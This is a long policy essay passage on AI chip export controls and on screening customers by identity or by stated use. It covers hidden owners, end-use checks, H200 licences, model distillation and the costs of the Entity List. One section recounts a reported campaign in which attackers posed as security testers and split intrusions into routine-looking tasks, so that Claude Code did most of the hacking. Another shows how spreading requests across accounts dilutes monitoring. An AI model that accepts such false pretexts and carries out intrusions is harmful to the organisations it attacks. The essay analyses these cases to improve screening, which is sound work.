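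China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies even more widely, requiring organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends abroad, and Huawei denies that the government could make it spy on customers. A screener who thinks this law is decisive can check where a company is based instead of tracing its shareholders. American chip rules already work largely this way, because they depend on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Even this simpler test needed clarifying, and in May 2026 BIS confirmed that it covered subsidiaries abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap, and that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months.

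Lowering the threshold in the 50 percent rule would cover more firms in which a listed party has influence without a majority, but it would also make clearing an innocent customer harder. An exporter can now stop searching once it knows that unlisted parties own more than half of a customer, because the remaining shares can't add up to 50 percent. With a threshold of 25 percent, the exporter would have to account for more than 75 percent of the shares, and with a threshold of 10 percent, more than 90. That may be impossible for a company with thousands of small shareholders. Many ownership registers, including Britain's, record only people who hold more than 25 percent or control the company in some other way.

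A lower threshold would also extend the rule further down chains of companies, because the rule counts a company's whole stake once that company is restricted. Suppose a listed firm owns exactly the threshold share of B, B owns the same share of C, and C owns the same share of D. With a 50 per cent threshold, the listed firm's economic share of D is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. With a 25 per cent threshold, it is about 1.6 per cent, and D would still be restricted even if an unconnected investor owned the other three-quarters.

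A different ownership threshold would not have exposed any of the hidden arrangements above. Huawei reportedly used another designer's name and gave money through a foundation, and as far as is known it held no shares in the designer or the foundation. The AI developers used false identities, and MiniMax's shell company had a hidden parent. A lower threshold would help with minority owners who are already visible, such as the state fund with 20 per cent of the invented crop-drone company, but only if the government had listed the fund.

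### Does hiding cost enough to matter?

Defenders of entity screening can accept all this and reply that concealment is expensive. A barred firm has to pay intermediaries, work in smaller batches and rebuild its arrangements whenever someone discovers them. BNN Bloomberg's *Optica Cuts Ties With Huawei After Secret Funding Exposed* (2024) reported that the Optica Foundation stopped taking Huawei's money for the competition about a month after the story appeared. Sophgo lost TSMC as a supplier. Smugglers also risk prosecution, and the Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The value of those chips shows how much the accused had at stake, but also how much they allegedly tried to move.

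The best evidence for the reply comes from Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai. Anthropic reported that Zhipu tried to distil the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) then quoted an unnamed person who said that stronger safeguards against distillation had partly delayed Zhipu's next flagship model. Zhipu still got help from the less protected models and released a smaller model that month, so the delay is a modest success. It came from safeguards on what a model will reveal, which work even when the developer being targeted doesn't know who is asking.

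Vetting customers may have helped too. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it offers only to approved organisations. It could have missed some, but a vetted service has far fewer accounts to watch, and a proxy network can't quickly open thousands under false names.

The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. The US agencies found that distillation had significantly shortened the Chinese firms' development times and cut their costs. The agencies were comparing distillation with developing a model unaided, while the defenders claim that hidden access costs more than open access, so both could be true. But the agencies also found that the firms saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, which suggests that hidden access can be cheap.

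Exposure also did not stop the firms that Anthropic named in February. Its February count for DeepSeek was a little over 150,000 exchanges, and its July count was 12.1 million in 14 days. For Moonshot, the count rose from 3.4 million to 23 million in three months. Anthropic may have become better at detecting the exchanges, and the periods differ, but these increases give little reason to think that hiding had become too difficult. In chips, Huawei covertly obtained 2 million dies, a substantial number, although it might have bought more if it could have done so openly.

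### How to find out

Investigators usually look where something already seems wrong. The Commerce Department inspected Megaspeed after noticing suspicious activity, and TechInsights happened to be studying the processor that contained the die. Such investigations can't show what share of approved partners have a hidden backer, but auditing partners chosen at random could. If auditors examined 300 approved customers and found no hidden backer, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 had one, because at a rate of 1 per cent a sample of 300 would include no such customer only about one time in 20. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 audits that found no hidden backer.

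The audits would need better evidence than the original screening, or they would repeat its mistakes. Canada already checks random samples of research grants, but it compares names and main affiliations, which would not have exposed the Optica money. Auditors would need to trace payments to their source, interview staff and, for chips, find out where the finished products went. They could cut costs by sampling more heavily among customers with little history or large orders, as long as they adjusted the totals to correct for the uneven sampling.

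Officials could also test the screen by setting up front companies whose owners they know, having them apply to buy chips or model access, and counting how many get through. This would help them estimate how often the screen misses front companies, which they can't learn from exposed cases alone. The estimate could be too low if officials are less inventive than smugglers. AI companies could run the same test on their own sign-up process at little expense.

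The cost of concealment is easier to measure, because barred firms pay for it. Researchers could compare what proxy services charge for access to Claude or GPT with the official price, and the price of smuggled Nvidia chips in China with the price in Singapore. A large, lasting premium would support the defenders of entity screening, even if the audits found many hidden owners.

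## Can a project's purpose be known and enforced?

A screener who judges projects by their use can ignore hidden owners but has to rely on a stated purpose. That purpose must be true at approval and stay true for as long as the customer has the goods or the knowledge.

### How a stated purpose can mislead

Applicants can lie about a project's purpose. In 2008 and 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested American sellers of sensitive equipment with a made-up company. Kutz (2009), in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, told a House subcommittee that the investigators had used false names and rented mailboxes to buy parts suitable for nuclear weapons, guided missiles and improvised bombs. One manufacturer asked new customers to state the end use on a form, accepted the investigators' answer and sold them the part. The law did not require domestic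 sellers to look into buyers or their plans, though a seller could be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that a buyer meant to export the item. The investigators then mailed dummy versions of some items abroad without being stopped.

The government has since put more effort into enforcement than into the duties of domestic sellers. In 2010 President Obama ordered the agencies that police exports to set up a joint coordination centre, and in May 2025 BIS issued guidance to help the industry keep advanced chips from being diverted. Domestic sellers of most kinds of sensitive goods still have no general duty to verify what a buyer wants them for.

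Asking the customer more questions doesn't help if the seller's own staff are part of the deception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 describes a March 2026 case in which prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. One of the accused had co-founded the manufacturer, Super Micro, and sat on its board.

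Honest applicants cause a different problem when their plans change. The hypothetical crop-drone company might truthfully say in its application that it wants to find thistles, then three years later accept a ministry contract to look for people crossing a border. Officials can attach conditions to a licence to prevent this, but they also have to maintain those conditions. In June 2025 GAO reported that BIS had changed or removed licence conditions without consulting the other agencies that had reviewed the applications. BIS said the conditions it removed were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

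General-purpose tools are the hardest case, because even an honest customer whose plans don't change has no single purpose to declare. A reviewer can ask what a plant detector finds, but a company that buys 10,000 AI chips will run thousands of different jobs on them, many of which it hasn't thought of yet. Large AI models pose the same problem, because a security team and a criminal may type the same request. The problem also makes the exemption for recommender systems in BIS's remote computing rule hard to police.

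### How officials check end uses abroad

BIS sends officers to check whether exported goods are where they should be and are being used as the buyer said. It completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from just over 1,400 in 60 countries the year before. Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of them. BIS had only 11 such officers abroad in 2025, so each would have done nearly 150 checks, or about three a week, often in several countries.

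Staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports, do some of the remaining checks. In a 2025 report on firearms, GAO found that neither agency had guidance on keeping these potentially conflicting duties separate.

Nearly all the checks come after the goods have arrived. Only 54 of the 1,840 took place before BIS decided on a licence, in a year when it processed about 30,500 applications. For the other applications, officials relied on documents, intelligence and the exporter's account of the customer.

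In China and Hong Kong the checks are especially thin. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks there in five years:

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
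| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

Most of these exports were probably ordinary goods that nobody needed to check, so the last column makes coverage look worse than it was. The increase in 2023 came after BIS announced in October 2022 its policy of listing companies whose governments keep inspectors out. If that threat changed Beijing's mind, entity screening made it possible to check uses at all.

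China still limits the checks. It must approve each one, and American officers must carry it out within 180 days of shipment, according to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs* (2024), a law firm's summary of a congressional report. In other countries they have up to five years. A customer in China who intends to divert a machine therefore only has to wait six months.

BIS also failed to follow up many of the checks it had ordered. The inspector general found 99 of the 642 still open, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had not put a Chinese party with a bad result on its internal watch list, and in five it had not opened a preliminary investigation. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations but rejected the finding that its enforcement was inadequate,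 arguing that end-use checks are only one part of it. That is a fair point, but the inspector general called the checks the primary way BIS verifies that buyers use goods as intended.

BIS rates each check favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer could not complete it, unverified. Its annual report does not give the share in each category. The nearest published figure comes from the State Department, which runs a separate programme for arms exports. *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that more than a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable. The firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* puts the share at somewhat less than a third in fiscal 2025. Because officials check the shipments that worry them, these figures are a poor guide to the rate among all exports, and a poorer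 one to the rate among chip exports.

### The H200 licences

In January 2026 the American government began an unusually detailed experiment in certifying what exports are for. Until then, it had presumed it would refuse licences to send China the Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case if the exporter certifies a list of facts. Several of these requirements protect American supply. For example, the computing power sent to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have received from the same chip.

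The conditions on how the chips may be used are stricter on paper than anything in the university rules. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no military user will get remote access. It must also send BIS the buyer's account of the customer screening that the rule requires. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may give models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence without BIS's agreement. That last condition could be among the easier ones to enforce because Chinese developers often publish their models, although a published model does not reveal which chips it was trained on.

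An independent American laboratory has to examine every shipment, though it may test only a sample of the chips. It measures their speed and memory, which confirms that they are H200s. Nobody independent has to check what the buyer does with them. BIS says it will routinely confirm the exporter's statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. After shipment, this probably means relying on the same officers, who still need Beijing's permission.

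In February, Nvidia had not accepted the government's customer-screening condition as then drafted, according to a Reuters report relayed in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later cited three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

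On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records for H200s and similar AMD chips. Exporters had asked to send 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies and together account for about 31 per cent of the approved chips.

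This does not prove that BIS broke its own rule. A "military end user" in export law is a narrower category than a company on the Pentagon's list. DJI was listed without any finding that it worked for the army, and some of the recipients were listed only after BIS had approved their licences. But the approvals show the problem with requiring buyers to state the purpose of a general-purpose tool. Tencent runs games, payments and a cloud service, and its certificate has to cover all of these and whatever its cloud customers do.

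The committee said that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low. Giving every sale the same rating doesn't help reviewers tell the sales apart. Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, described as suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. The published accounts do not establish that BIS approved sales to either firm.

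BIS's defenders can point to the refusals and delays. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, said that BIS had approved only about one chip in four, which did not look to him like indiscriminate approval. Nvidia said that the review took more than six months and came with strict conditions, and BIS said that several agencies took part. The low approval rate shows that officials refused some requests, but it would be better evidence of careful review if records showed that the refused buyers were the riskier ones.

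The experiment then ended early. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Larger deliveries followed, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

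So the Chinese government has done more than the American certificates to limit what Chinese firms got. The certificates have barely been tested, and BIS has not announced results from any inspection of the delivered chips. If the 180-day limit still applies, by the end of February 2027 officers will have lost the right to check chips shipped in August 2026, although those chips will work for years after that.

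### The attackers who said they were defenders

An AI company can watch a customer more closely than BIS can watch a chip. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a few of them.

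The operators gave Claude a false purpose, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be carrying out defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical jobs that each seemed routine, such as looking for weaknesses in a system or sorting through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

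Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 because its size and persistence eventually looked suspicious. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The false story had worked long enough for the campaign to get under way.

This is Anthropic's own account, and the company did not publish technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other security teams could have used to check it. Anthropic also sells security tools, so it benefits somewhat commercially from a story about AI-run attacks that its own staff caught. But announcing that spies successfully used its product is awkward for a company, and the account does not depend on the precise share of the work that Claude did.

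### Approval and monitoring

"Screening" covers two activities. Approval is a review before the transfer, based on the applicant's statements and whatever officials or companies can find out independently. Monitoring is watching what the recipient does afterwards. In the espionage case, monitoring caught the misuse. Approval had hardly been tried, because Anthropic then let customers use Claude Code without first examining their purpose. The company later introduced tiered access programmes, in which it asks for proof of professional testing.

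For the H200, by contrast, BIS examined applications for months and attached many conditions, but it can see little of what happens afterward. The inspector general's audit suggests that even where BIS arranged to check, it did not always act on what it found.

A big advantage of monitoring over approval is that evidence builds up. Suppose that one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and that each request an attacker sends is only 1.05 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary customer. One request is almost no evidence, but 200 of them multiply the odds by 1.05 to the power of 200, or about 17,000, which makes the customer more likely than not to be an attacker. If the attacker spreads the same work over ten accounts, with 20 requests each, the odds on each account rise only 2.65 times, and the chance that it belongs to an attacker is still only about 1 in 3,800. This is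 why companies put so much effort into linking accounts. The calculation overstates how well monitoring works, because real requests are not independent and an honest tester may send much the same sequence.

Approval can improve monitoring by recording what the customer is supposed to be doing. If a firm has told Anthropic that it tests a particular bank's security, a probe of a foreign ministry stands out. Without that record, the probe looks like any other security test. An applicant's statement is therefore useful even when nobody can verify it, because an applicant who lied must either keep acting as described or risk being noticed.

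Monitoring works only while the supplier keeps control of what it supplies. A company can read requests to its own model but not to one that a customer has downloaded. Chips fall in between, because a data centre operator controls them but an American exporter does not. Congress is considering ways to change that. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* announced progress on a bill that, as introduced in 2025, would have required exported AI chips to be able to report their location. Location data would show that a chip had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but not that a chip in the right building was being used for a prohibited purpose.

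Monitoring can also put off legitimate customers. A law firm or a hospital may not want a supplier's staff reading its requests, even the few that software has flagged. Some of these customers will move to models they can run on their own machines, where nobody monitors their use.

### Projects that specialists can read

Specific projects are still worth reviewing despite the problems with chips and language models. In the crop-drone case, the laboratory would struggle to fake its answers to a use screener's questions for long, because it has to build the model from the training pictures it shows the specialist. The specialist can then judge what the finished model could do, regardless of its stated purpose.

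Quantities can expose a lie in the same way. Triggered spark gaps, one of the items GAO's investigators bought, are high-voltage switches that hospitals use in medical equipment and that can also detonate nuclear weapons. Kutz mentions an earlier case in which smugglers sending them to Pakistan claimed they were for medical use. The investigators' fictitious company also got a quote for up to 100 more. An engineer who services hospital machines could quickly tell whether a buyer of that size plausibly needed so many. A sales clerk processing a credit card would have no reason to question the order. Canada's funders refer few enough research applications for security review that officials could check each one this way.

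This reply is convincing for the crop project and for most university research, but less so as the output becomes more general. If the laboratory were building a detector that could learn any object from ten pictures, the specialist would have to say that it could do nearly everything, and the decision would depend on whether to trust the company. A reviewer who sets out to screen general-purpose tools by use may therefore end up screening them by entity, roughly as BIS did when it based its remote computing rule on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters.

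### What would settle the question

The cheapest step, which BIS could take immediately, is to publish how many of its 1,840 checks ended in each rating. Random audits would show how often approved buyers in general break their commitments, and would also help find hidden owners.

Researchers could also test whether specialists can recognise a harmful project. They could mix old proposals that later turned out to have contributed to a weapons programme with ordinary ones from the same fields and years, remove the names, and ask reviewers to pick out the harmful ones. They could give a second group only the names and owners. The known harmful cases are few and perhaps unusually careless, so a good score would be weak evidence that reviewers could catch a clever deceiver. But if reviewers did no better than chance, the case for use screening would be much weaker.

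AI companies could extend the test with front companies by having trusted outsiders apply for restricted access under invented purposes, then use it for something else against test systems. The share of applicants approved would show how often the approval process misses a false purpose. To assess monitoring, the companies could compare the time between the first misuse and the first alarm with the time an attacker needs to do damage. In Anthropic's 2025 case, the alarm seems to have come too late for a few of the targets, though detection may have improved since.

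For chips, whether a declared purpose can be enforced is an open technical question. Engineers could test this by running language-model training and recommender systems on the same cluster, disguising some of the jobs, and seeing whether an observer with access only to power use and network traffic could tell them apart. If so, a data centre could enforce a declared purpose without reading its customers' data. Otherwise, officials will have to keep controlling chips by how many a customer gets and who the customer is.

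## Does excluding a partner slow it down, and at what cost?

Restricting who gets a chip protects people only if a refused customer can't easily replace it. Economists have begun to measure whether firms on the US Entity List can find replacements. Every listing has a date, so researchers can follow a firm before and after it is listed and compare it with similar firms that stayed off the list.

### What happens to a firm after listing

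The largest estimates come from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found enough financial data to follow 149 firms from the 1,227 Chinese names on the list. They compared these firms with others in the same Chinese industries that BIS had not listed, or had not yet listed. After listing, a firm's revenue was on average 58 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, its total assets 36 per cent lower and its workforce 33 per cent smaller. The gap in revenue grew from 35 per cent after one year to 82 per cent after five, though the five-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020.

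Listed firms spent their cash and shrank, but their solvency did not measurably worsen. This result may understate the harm, because the sample includes only firms that reported data for at least three years after listing and so omits any that collapsed sooner.

It is surprising that a rule about what a firm can buy should hurt its sales so much. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products get worse without American parts, that customers avoid a listed supplier, or that the firm cannot make enough to fill its orders. But a group could also move business to a sister company that is not on the list, so that the listed firm's revenue fell sharply while the group's stayed the same. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see such companies, and Huawei had many unlisted subsidiaries, so some of the 58 per cent may be business that moved within the group.

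Patents are closer than sales to what officials worry about. In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) identified 182 listed firms in an international patent database and matched listed firms with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patenting records. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14 per cent after adjusting for how often other inventors cited the patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such ties did not patent less, and on some measures patented more. The tenth of firms with the most valuable patent holdings in each industry lost less than the rest, and probably include many of the firms officials most want to slow down.

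Other studies have found that listing stimulates research. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, reports significant increases in both patent applications and research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that research intensity rose by about 17 per cent in the following year, and attributes the rise partly to government subsidies. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending or research intensity when they matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones.

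Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers measure effort. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by sales. A firm that sells 100 million yuan of goods and spends 10 million on research has an intensity of 10 per cent. If its sales fall by 58 per cent, to 42 million, and it halves its research budget to 5 million, its intensity rises to about 12 per cent. Counting patent applications is also an imperfect measure, because a trivial invention counts as much as an important one.

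### The 2007 military end-use rule

The closest study to one of use screening looks at an older rule. In 2007 BIS began requiring a licence for certain dual-use products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. BIS had proposed a longer list of products and dropped some after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported products on the final list with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

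Relative to the comparison firms, the affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent, and their total imports of those products fell by 55.4 per cent. Other countries therefore replaced only part of the American supply. But the affected firms' research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the controlled products.

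Liu and colleagues explain that American exporters, especially smaller ones, had trouble working out which Chinese customers had military ties, and that many avoided any sale that might expose them to legal risk. So a rule about military use, which should leave most civilian trade alone, can also lead exporters to avoid many harmless sales if they cannot judge the use. The comparison isn't perfect, because officials dropped products partly because they had less military value or because other countries also sold them.

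Exclusion can slow a firm down at first but make it stronger later. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing American suppliers sets a firm's abilities back by 30 per cent, but the extra research it then does raises its yearly improvement from 10 per cent to 15. It would take about eight years to reach the level it would have had without the exclusion, or about four if its yearly improvement rose to 20 per cent. After that it would be ahead and would no longer depend on a supplier that might refuse it. Eight years covers several generations of AI chips but perhaps only one of fighter aircraft, so the value of the delay depends heavily on the technology.

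### What a refused partner can replace

A refused partner can look for another supplier, make the thing itself or read about it in a journal. Buying elsewhere is easiest for goods that several countries produce. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that listed Chinese firms lost American suppliers but replaced them with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Foreign firms that already supplied them also earned more. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, kept selling to Chinese firms for years before the Dutch government restricted its exports. The number of suppliers does not show whether the new parts were as good as the old ones, so the Chinese firms' sales could still have fallen sharply.

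Advanced AI chips are much harder to replace, because few companies can make them. That is presumably why Huawei went to such trouble to get dies from TSMC. Computing power was easy to replace as long as Chinese firms could rent the same chips abroad. Model access is easier still if a slightly weaker model will do, since anyone can download a good one. Money is the easiest of all to replace for a company backed by a rich state.

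Know-how that passes between people seems to be the hardest to replace. This is the most likely reason the patent losses fell on firms with American collaborators, and there is similar evidence from universities. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese researchers who had often written papers with Americans, and never with Europeans, with those who had often written with Europeans and never with Americans. After the American government tightened its rules on research ties with China in 2018, citations to the first group's work fell by 6 per cent and their papers in top journals by about 9 per cent, relative to the second group. Researchers in the first group found new co-authors, but these had weaker records. The losses were largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominate.

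Aghion and colleagues estimate that China would have published roughly 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, without the US government's 2018 actions on Chinese research ties. China's total scientific output was only about 4 per cent lower as a result, and it kept rising. The estimate covers all of those actions, including criminal investigations, so it does not isolate the effect of a list.

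For *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, Lu and Xiao (2025) collected more than 360,000 papers from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities that were all on the Entity List by the end of 2020. The universities' joint papers with Americans increased until 2019 and then fell, while their papers with other Chinese institutions and with other countries kept increasing until 2023. Lu and Xiao say they have not measured a causal effect. They had no comparison group of unlisted Chinese universities, and they mention that the United States also refused visas to growing numbers of the seven universities' students and staff.

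Excluding a partner cannot keep published results from it. If the crop laboratory published its work, a refused drone company would mainly lose the year its engineer would have spent there.

### What American companies lose

Crosignani and colleagues found that when BIS put a Chinese customer on one of its lists, the average American supplier's share price fell 2.5 per cent further than market movements would explain, within about 20 trading days. The loss in market value averaged $857 million per supplier and totalled $130 billion for the 156 suppliers in the sample. These figures are investors' estimates of lost future profits. The sample covers customers added to the Unverified List and the military end-user list as well as the Entity List.

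The suppliers also lost business. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent compared with exporters of similar size in the same industry that sold to unlisted Chinese customers. In the three years after a listing, they did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list. They did so 50 to 75 per cent more often than similar exporters, and they took on 60 to 68 per cent fewer new Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared either that these customers would pass goods to a listed firm or that BIS would list them next. No official ordered these false alarms, and they don't appear in any government count of refusals. Defenders of the lists can reply that this caution also closes some routes for diversion, and nobody knows how many of the dropped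 customers would have passed anything on.

### What scientists lose

Studies of American scientists measure the effects of different kinds of pressure, but few measure the effect of a list of excluded partners. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating grant holders suspected of hiding ties to foreign institutions. Jia, Roberts and colleagues, in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, studied the publications of more than 113,000 scientists between 2015 and 2021. American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially when citations were taken into account. Aghion and colleagues judge the loss per scientist similar to the one they found in China. According to Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, both countries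 published less than the rest of the world in the most affected fields in 2019 and 2020.

The journal version, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, describes interviews with 12 scientists, most of whom had worked with China or planned to. Nearly all were reluctant to start or continue projects there, and NIH had suspended the funding of two of them for several years. The NIH investigations are closer to entity screening than criminal cases are, because they concerned affiliations. But NIH was looking for unreported ties, while a ban also applies to scientists who report everything. Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH's director, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers (quoted in *Pandora's Box*).

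The Justice Department's China Initiative, a criminal enforcement programme, ran from 2018 to 2022. *Presumed Competent* reports that it led to charges against more than two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, and that scientists of Chinese origin are now less likely to apply for federal grants and some have considered leaving the country. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Among those who had recently done research involving China, 16 per cent had ended or suspended a collaboration early. The most common reason, which 61 per cent gave, was to keep their distance from Chinese collaborators because of the Initiative. Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued in *The China Initiative must end* that the programme had found very little evidence of stolen trade secrets. Supporters could answer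 that prosecutions also deter people, which a count of convictions would not show.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, measures the effects of general tension. It matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. After 2018 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the second.

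Many of the scientists changed subjects, and those who did largely kept up with the comparison group in federal funding, while those who stayed with their old topics fell behind. But changing subjects did not protect early-career scientists, scientists of Asian descent (whom Li and colleagues identified with software that guesses ethnicity from names) or people in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology. The data can't show whether agencies turned these scientists down or the scientists stopped applying, and each would call for a different remedy.

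In these studies, a scientist counted as exposed if any Chinese colleague had co-written enough papers with them, whatever the colleague's employer or subject. The studies therefore show the effects of suspicion directed at a whole country. Restricting only a short list of military institutes would presumably disrupt less research, if scientists trusted officials to keep to the list. Case-by-case review may also deter fewer people, since Canadian applications covered by the partnership guidelines rose from about 83 to 95 a month, although a new fund accounts for some of the increase.

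### Four days at NeurIPS

A dispute in March 2026 shows how exclusion can spread to published research. On 23 March the foundation that runs NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, released a handbook that required paper submissions to comply with US sanctions. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the handbook pointed to a government database that includes dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* also lists Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected. Earlier rules had barred a narrower group.

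The China Association for Science and Technology accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life, according to Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. It also withdrew travel money from scientists who planned to attend and called for a boycott. Researchers outside China also objected. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who had reviewed for the conference since 2020, refused to review papers, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who had no connection to any listed institution, also refused. On 27 March NeurIPS withdrew the rule, said it had issued it in error and apologised, as Baptista reported for Reuters.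 The Wire China found that the damage continued after the reversal.

The rule would have been a poor way to stop capability transfer. Huawei's researchers could not have presented their results, but they could still have read everyone else's, so most of the lost knowledge would have been Huawei's contributions to the rest of the field. Huawei would also have lost reviewers' comments and some prestige, which have some value to a company that wants to recruit.

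The law probably did not require so much. According to Caixin Global, the Treasury's sanctions office has allowed ordinary peer review and copyediting since 2004, although rewriting a sanctioned party's paper or co-writing one could count as a forbidden service. The conference organisers, who are not sanctions lawyers, reacted much as American exporters did to the 2007 rule. The organisers' rule lasted only four days, so the episode is evidence of how scientists respond to such exclusions, not of what the exclusions would achieve over time.

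### What the figures leave out

Defenders of exclusion can object that these studies count its losses but miss its main benefit. If a physicist from a weapons academy never learns how to run a particular experiment, no database of patents or papers will record that. A smaller listed firm isn't necessarily less dangerous, and one with a growing patent count may still lack the one skill its army needed. CSIS, the Washington think tank, made a related point in discussing the work by Jia and colleagues. It accepted that reducing Chinese access to American research may be desirable on security grounds whatever the wider effects, but urged policymakers to take those effects into account.

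This is a good reason not to treat falling citations as proof that a policy has failed. It is a weaker reason to think the policy has worked, because the same argument could be made for a useless rule. Defenders could say in advance what they expect to see if a policy works. Goods offer the best chance of a test, since a part that gets through sometimes turns up later, as TSMC's die did in Huawei's processor. Investigators could take apart a fixed sample of Chinese products and captured weapons every year and count the restricted American parts. No comparable test exists for know-how, where the defenders' argument is strongest.

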